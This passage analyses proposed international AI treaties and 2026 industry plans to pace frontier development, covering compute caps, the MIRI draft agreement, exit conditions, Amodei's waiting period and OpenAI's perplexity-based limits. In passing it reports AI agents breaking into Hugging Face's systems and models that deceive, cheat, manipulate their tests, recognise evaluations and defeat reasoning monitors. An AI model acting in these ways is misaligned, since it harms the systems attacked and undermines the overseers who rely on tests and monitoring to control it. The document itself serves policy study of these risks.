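The second design avoids much of this argument by using a numerical limit. Miotti (2023) drafted such a treaty with Akash Wasil in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, using two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, a developer must show that it is following appropriate safeguards, such as security rules, outside audits and predictions of the model's dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, states prohibit both civilian and military AI systems. They also prohibit AI that is human-level or more capable, however little computation it needs.

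These thresholds were low even for 2023. Sixteen H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, could reach 10^21 FLOP in less than a day. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 36 times the compute set by the higher threshold. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so companies would have had to withdraw models that people were already using.

Under the draft, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds and would be expected to lower them as training becomes more efficient. Each state would also prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly. The state would have to show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the Moratorium Threshold, or cut off access to a dangerous model. This provision would also be useful in a conditional treaty, because a promise to pause is not very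 credible if the government has never practiced carrying it out.

Proposed caps on training compute vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Only four give figures, and their limits on total training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. A later proposal by Miotti would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^27. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so a cap of 10^27 would eventually stop further growth, while a cap of 10^24 would require developers to return to much smaller runs.

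### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. MIRI had argued in 2024 that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on course to make such a system safe before someone builds it, and that a halt might need to last for decades.

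The draft has four rules for training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved methods and accept monitoring.
- Training with less than 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.

A limit on unmonitored hardware supports these rules. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors can visit. Under favourable assumptions, sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold but could not practically reach the prohibited level. States would have 120 days to find the larger clusters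 and move them to declared sites. The owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would handle the agreement's daily operation. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing, wherever it took place. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI. Other governments might find it hard to accept, because Washington or Beijing could block a fairly small training run in India or France.

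Verification starts with the chips because they are expensive and few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines they require. Taiwan could not easily join such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one it has for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it follows it and admits nuclear inspectors. In the data centres, inspectors would measure power use and network traffic and rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

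Finding the chips would be harder than monitoring them once found. Intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power supply. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit is far lower, at sixteen. They also estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

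The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most twenty inspections a year in any one country. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either of its first two members could block an inspection on its own territory, which is where the other would most want one. The two countries would have to rely instead on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom the parties promise to protect from retaliation and to offer asylum.

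The enforcement provisions probably go further than most governments would accept. If sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council failed, a party could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities to stop another state from building superintelligence, and the other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", so many states would dispute that it permits an attack on a data centre. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and could still be attacked afterwards. Scher and colleagues wanted to make leaving difficult because one departure might start a race.

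### Why the limit comes before the danger

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it, and they fear that developers would discover a dangerous capability only after creating it.

By then the states would have a harder problem. If running a finished model could cause a catastrophe, governments would need to control the use of AI as well as its training. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same agreement, describes what this would involve. Monitors would have to recognise prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons, or make sure that chips ran only approved models. States would also have to supervise even small clusters if these were powerful enough to run the dangerous model. Waiting would make the chips harder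 to track and give governments time to build secret facilities.

This is a strong argument against relying on a late trigger, but it also weakens the case for adopting the 2025 draft as it stands. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, running them did not obviously seem enough to bring superintelligence much closer. By December 2026, that judgment was much more doubtful. AI was doing a growing share of the leading developers' research, and OpenAI had released a model that it rated Critical for cyberattacks. A limit on new training would leave all these models running. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, states that signed now would need some controls on use from the start.

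The draft restricts research as well, which its supporters expect to be controversial. It would prohibit or control work that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for training across many small sites and designs for more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain free. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the restrictions:

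- Better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. Eventually they might have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong.
- Progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, or about two years of ordinary progress at once.
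- Some quite different approach to AI might succeed with very little computation, and then counting chips would be useless.

Governments would check on researchers by interviewing them, following their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. Offering researchers other jobs could help as much as penalties. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice. The restrictions would also raise questions about free speech. The United States treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces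 it, even privately, and its courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up both benefits from AI and America's technological lead, and that states could misuse the monitoring for repression. They think the alternative is worse, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so their appendix sketches a gradual approach. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would later notify each other of large training runs, then test ways of verifying how chips are used, and only then accept limits.

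A conditional treaty would be much easier for states to sign, because it restricts them little until an institute finds a serious danger. But the institute may find the danger too late, or its government may be unwilling to accept the finding. A treaty that begins with a cap is much simpler to apply, but if the cap is too low, states lose useful models without becoming safer. The two treaties differ less in their administrative burdens than in their restrictions, because even the conditional treaty needs extensive monitoring of chips and data centres. Institutes cannot audit a training run they do not know about.

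### When a limit should end

A treaty that begins with a limit still needs a condition for relaxing that limit, rather than for imposing it. In Miotti's draft, an international agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several signs that a halt might end, including years of success in solving problems of AI alignment (making systems pursue the aims people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

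*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to limit training compute, while some weaker states remain outside the agreement. It also assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mostly to protect their reputations. The paper distinguishes conditions for relaxing the limit, perhaps in several steps, from conditions for ending the agreement.

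Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition, listed here from most to least important. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies do everything they can to satisfy it on paper. Preservation of sovereignty means a state can still change course if its own view of AI changes. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Precedent means earlier treaties have successfully used something similar. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The table gives Finke's grades for seven possible conditions.

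| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| None in the text; parties must all agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
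| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. For example, the absence of AI-related incidents gets a high grade for verifiability, although Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. A period without incidents involving limited models would be weak evidence about more powerful ones.

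Only progress in preparedness scores high for accuracy. By this Finke means both research that makes AI safer and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. A council of experts might judge this progress, or the treaty might name problems that researchers have to solve, such as building a capable model that nobody can trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

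Finke also looked at how earlier weapons and environmental treaties end, and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved. Their provisions on ending mostly cover states that want to leave. Finke considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted detailed technical limits on their nuclear forces and sophisticated ways of verifying compliance. START was to last fifteen years, and the parties could then extend it by five. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice under an extraordinary-events clause like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

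Finke's recommendation has the same basic form with shorter periods. The limit would last five years, and the parties could agree to extend it by two. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, which the states would have to approve. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke takes the idea of settling the conditions later from the ozone agreements, which also left precise measures until after signing. Unlike the ozone measures, the limit on AI would apply from the first day, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

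A state could leave on four months' notice, compared with six under START and twelve in the MIRI draft. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

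The fixed terms of START and its successors gave both sides regular opportunities to renegotiate, but did not ensure that another agreement would follow. The Soviet Union collapsed a few months after signing START, and the United States and Russia later negotiated replacements. The last of these, New START, had a ten-year term and received its five-year extension, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out, and the treaty has now expired.

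Under Finke's proposal, the limit ends if the states cannot agree on conditions or on an extension. A government that wanted to resume large training runs would only need to refuse every proposal for five years. Developers who expected this would use the last months to prepare, as Finke recognises. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock leaves the limit in place. The agreement has no end date and the council can change it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limit forever. Each rule favours one side in a deadlock, and negotiators would probably argue over which to adopt at least as hard as over the conditions.

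Five years may also be too long if the supply of computation keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries under this condition. With more computation, a country that cheats can reach the old frontier sooner, so its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides until about month 19. Safety research that both countries carry out and can verify extends this to between 25 and 26 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. The exact figures depend on the example, but the mechanism seems realistic. It supports a provision in the MIRI draft that would let the council limit the yearly production of AI chips.

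Finke believes that a limit on capabilities might not need an exit condition. States could restrict only systems that can copy themselves without help or carry out cyberattacks at a stated level, much as company frameworks do. Such a limit would address the danger directly. Finke nevertheless prefers a compute limit for now, because nobody has defined levels of capability in a way that developers could not get around, and because people disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. But states would face much the same difficulty when relaxing a compute limit, since they would have to judge how dangerous the next, larger models were likely to be.

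## Proposals of 2026 to agree in advance when to slow down

The treaty drafts came mostly from researchers outside the AI companies. In 2026 several people who run those companies proposed that developers, and eventually states, agree in advance when to slow down. They made these proposals because their companies' models had begun to do a large share of the work of building better models.

### From testing releases to pacing research

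In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Every model trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to undergo independent testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the government concluded from the tests that a model posed an unacceptable risk, it could block the release. Compute would determine only which models were tested, and a finding of risk would trigger the obligation, as in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed.

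The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic wanted to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that a developer could not pick the most lenient one.

Until then Amodei had asked mainly for laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. He thought nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 about what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have been burdensome and still missed the worst dangers. By June 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. This is close to the timeline Karnofsky sketched in 2024, in which regulation would follow voluntary commitments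 after about two years.

A rule about releases does little to constrain a model that only its developer uses, and much of the concern in 2026 was about such models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about automating AI research, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

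The letter's signatories want the option of slowing down later, but the letter has no trigger and they do not promise to do anything. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. An if-then commitment between states would also need those means.

Amodei signed the letter, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By December, Kaplan and Pachocki disagreed about how to measure the frontier of AI, whose advance they wanted to pace. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

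### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would exceed the $100 billion threshold that Karnofsky had used to identify the most serious threats.

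His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
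3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. Coordination among the companies is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

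Unlike the triggers in company frameworks, a limit on the rate of progress does not require anyone to list the dangerous capabilities beforehand, which helps if the worst danger is one that no one has thought of. However, the parties need a measure of progress that they all accept, and they may slow harmless improvements along with dangerous ones.

Amodei does not want to stop training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. This answers an old objection to pauses, that nobody would know what to do with the time.

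The evaluators are the most advanced part of the plan. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only when a government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that Anthropic has broken a promise but cannot fine it. Amodei in effect replies that the voluntary arrangement comes first and the law should follow. In November he included embedded evaluators in his proposal for legislation.

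### Warning indicators between rivals

Evaluators inside an American company do not tell the Chinese government what American laboratories are doing, or the reverse. Shlomit Wagman (2026) starts from this problem in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. She thinks each side will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is also held back. She would limit the agreement to dangers from which neither government gains, such as a system escaping control or helping someone cause a biological catastrophe, because the two are unlikely to agree on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI.

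Her proposal is the closest of the year's to an if-then commitment between states. The parties would agree on early-warning indicators before anyone had built a catastrophically dangerous model. If the indicators showed that developers were approaching such a capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause. Wagman suggests several possible indicators:

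- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help.
- Models try to manipulate their tests in increasingly sophisticated ways.
- Models make sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
- A developer's use of compute or chips rises unusually fast.
- A developer adopts methods that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

The indicators would be easier to agree on than a permanent speed limit, and they give the parties time to act. Wagman adds development practices to the early-warning thresholds that scientists proposed at Venice in 2024. This is useful because an inspector may be able to see that a company has stopped recording its agents' work even if nobody can say how capable the agents are.

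Some indicators would be much easier for a foreign government to check than others. It might detect a rise in compute from power use and chip purchases, but only the company knows what share of its research AI does on its own. An agreement could, for example, require a slowdown once fewer than half of a developer's code changes needed a person's help (the share at Google DeepMind was 88 percent in October). But a company could keep the figure high by having someone glance at every change, so its rivals would learn little from it.

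Somebody would also have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying. Her former field offers some support for this. The Financial Action Task Force is not based on a treaty, but countries that it publicly lists for weak controls can find it harder to do business with foreign banks, and many have changed their laws to get off the list. It would be harder to put such pressure on the United States or China.

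### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei published a more definite plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government would have the power to block risky training. A developer that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

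Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

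The trigger in Amodei's proposal is unusually easy to apply, because a company knows when it has finished training a model and can compare its scores with those of earlier ones. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. But the obligation is weaker than in an ordinary if-then commitment, where the delay lasts until the safeguards are ready. Amodei's waiting period ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone has made the model safer. If the model turned out to be dangerous during the wait, other parts of the law would have to deal with it.

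The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the pledge hopelessly inadequate. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level.

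On that assumption, waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Häggström's criticism is therefore strong against the voluntary pledge but weaker against the proposed law. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step".

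Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, chiefly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build it safely. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing export controls on chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his response to the worry that China would overtake a slower United States. He argues that the United States has other ways of holding China back and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three bills in Congress for this purpose, including one on chip security.

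Mowshowitz agrees with this but rejects the premise that careful management and moderate caution will make the risks acceptably small. He notes that Amodei mostly asserts this premise rather than arguing for it. If the premise is wrong, a law that slows development by some months each time would only postpone the problem.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue that people should keep building smarter AI, and they propose two principles for doing so, which Stephen Downes (2026) quotes under the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive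 capability threshold.

The requirement for safeguards is an if-then commitment in the usual sense, applied to a series of thresholds. The limit relative to people rests on a different argument. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Good safeguards alone would then not justify going further. The limits could loosen as people became more confident in the safety techniques and as human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment.

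*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as one for AI laboratories to agree on among themselves. States could adopt the same thresholds, but would first need to know what they were. Downes calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards could be demanding, but it is a fair criticism of a movable limit. The companies could raise such a limit whenever they were about to reach it, as some have already done with limits in their own commitments.

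OpenAI's chief scientist had been more specific eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for one measure that all developers could report and use as a basis for shared safety standards. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes common limits that developers would commit not to cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which had already become less reliable with Astra. He wants an industry standard to specify both the limit and the milestone. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate such models and critically test one another's safety cases.

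### Perplexity as a trigger

Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss at that point is −ln *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* falls. The average loss over the whole text is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to this average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

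Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits would be based only partly on this measure. Pachocki makes it central because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, an enormous amount of data, and that later stages of training mostly put that intelligence to use. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives his main figures for log-perplexity. The other columns are calculated from those figures, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

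| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40 percent |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47 percent |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 percent |

These seemingly small differences accompanied very large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear in the last range and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that, in that range, current methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will recognise tests more often. These concerns are a good reason to set a limit before developers reach that range.

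There may not be much time to agree on when to slow down. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR (2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February. At the faster rate, a developer's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months, compared with around three years at the earlier rate.

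For an agreement between states, perplexity has some advantages over compute as a measure. It improves when better algorithms make training more efficient, while a compute threshold does not capture these gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure for pacing. Testers can also measure it directly after pretraining, before the developer has taught the model to use tools or act as an agent. The measurement is also the same whether people or AI systems did the research.

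Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

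Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI used part of its own codebase, which other companies cannot see. Their models might also predict it less well just because those companies write code differently. A text used to test every company's models would have to stay secret, because a developer could train on it. An AI security institute could keep the text, but it would need access to every new model to run the test.

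Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki had already conceded part of this argument in his post, since a model that reasons at length before answering can solve harder problems without its perplexity improving. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also make a model far better at hacking or research. A state that relied on perplexity alone could therefore miss a dangerous model.

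Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer near the limit could, for example, leave out some of the training data that resembles the test, so that the model predicted the test text worse but remained just as good at other work. He also expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because it would be the cheapest way to keep improving. This may be the most serious objection, because companies would comply with the limit while relying more on the kind of training that OpenAI suspended for two weeks in the summer.

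OpenAI answers that perplexity would be only one of several measurements. That is reasonable, but each measurement added to an agreement takes away some of the simplicity that made perplexity attractive. Anthropic faces a similar problem. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, so a compute threshold of the sort Amodei proposed in June would have to be quite low to cover them.

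Perplexity also cannot measure how far AI exceeds people, which Altman and Brockman want to limit. Language models have long been better than people at predicting the next token, so there is no useful human score to compare them with. Altman and Brockman's limit would need tests of what people and models can each accomplish.

The proposals so far differ as follows:

| Proposal | Trigger | Obligation | Who is bound | Who checks |
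|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | None | Develop the means to slow down | Nobody; a request to the US government | For the new tools to settle |
| Amodei, September | Progress faster than an agreed rate | Keep within the rate and meet common standards | Companies in democracies, then other states as far as possible | Embedded evaluators |
| Wagman, September | Agreed warning indicators | Slow or pause specified steps in development | The United States and China | Evaluators in part; cheating must be detectable and costly |
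| Amodei, November | A new model that advances the frontier | Wait before using it to build the next | Anthropic for 14 days; US developers for 60 to 90 days if the law passes | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI, November | Successive limits, based partly on perplexity | Demonstrate safeguards before going further | Frontier developers | Developers, under shared standards for evaluation and transparency |

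### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies proposing limits would be bound by them but might also profit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and spoke of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he doubts that a company can restrain an industry in which it has so much at stake. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

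Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day the waiting period was announced. This suggests that shareholders did not expect the pledge to cost the company much, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

OpenAI has a similar interest. A limit would stop the leading companies first, but it would also protect them from a newcomer with a better method. Testing, audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. OpenAI did give something up by publishing its perplexity figures, since competitors can use them to judge its progress, and Pachocki said the company had hesitated for that reason.

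Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic would keep supporting regulation despite being accused of this.

The details of Amodei's plan are a better answer to the charge that Anthropic is trying to capture its regulator. A company with that aim would probably want one federal law that stopped states from going further and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants a federal bill to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for harm. These terms make the charge less convincing, but Anthropic would still have an advantage as a large company that already does much of what the law would require.

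Wagman, who has no AI company to protect, thought it fair to ask whether the developers' warnings also served their competitive interests. She found the warnings harder to dismiss after the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and warned about the race towards self-improving AI when he left. The developers' motives matter less if somebody else sets the thresholds. Karpf's objection applies most strongly to OpenAI's proposal as it stands, because the companies would choose the limits and judge one another's safety cases.

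### Whether rival states would agree

Foreign policy and legal experts responded quickly to the proposals. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gathered its experts' assessments within days of Amodei's September essay. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Harold Koh, once the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton (2026) argue that the companies' warnings require urgent efforts to regulate AI through international law.

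James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argued at the end of August that the political conditions for an agreement were missing. He was responding to calls for a pact on AI and biological weapons, after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis thinks the parties must first see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then agree that it needs a joint response. In his view, China and Russia were unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States, and China appeared to believe that it could manage those risks without pausing development. He also thinks the talks must be small, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. He would not start at the UN or with companies as equals of states.

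Biological weapons seem to him a particularly poor subject. The same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes, which once led negotiators to consider restrictions on breweries, and nobody can verify much from a distance. He recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after misreading satellite images and soil samples. The accusation concerned nerve gas, but the case still illustrates the problem with remote evidence. He also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this.

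The argument about use is the weakest part of Lewis's case. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon apart from two small attacks, but Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Fear of infecting its own side may deter a government but not a small group that wants mass death. Karnofsky's trigger for biological weapons concerned such people, and a government can require safeguards against them at home without inspecting breweries.

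Lewis is more persuasive about politics, and the proposers have only a partial answer. Wagman would ask for agreement on a few catastrophes rather than on AI in general, which makes a shared view of the threat easier to reach. Amodei promised only to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and in November he could point to the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline helps governments learn about the same dangers but does not commit them to slow down.

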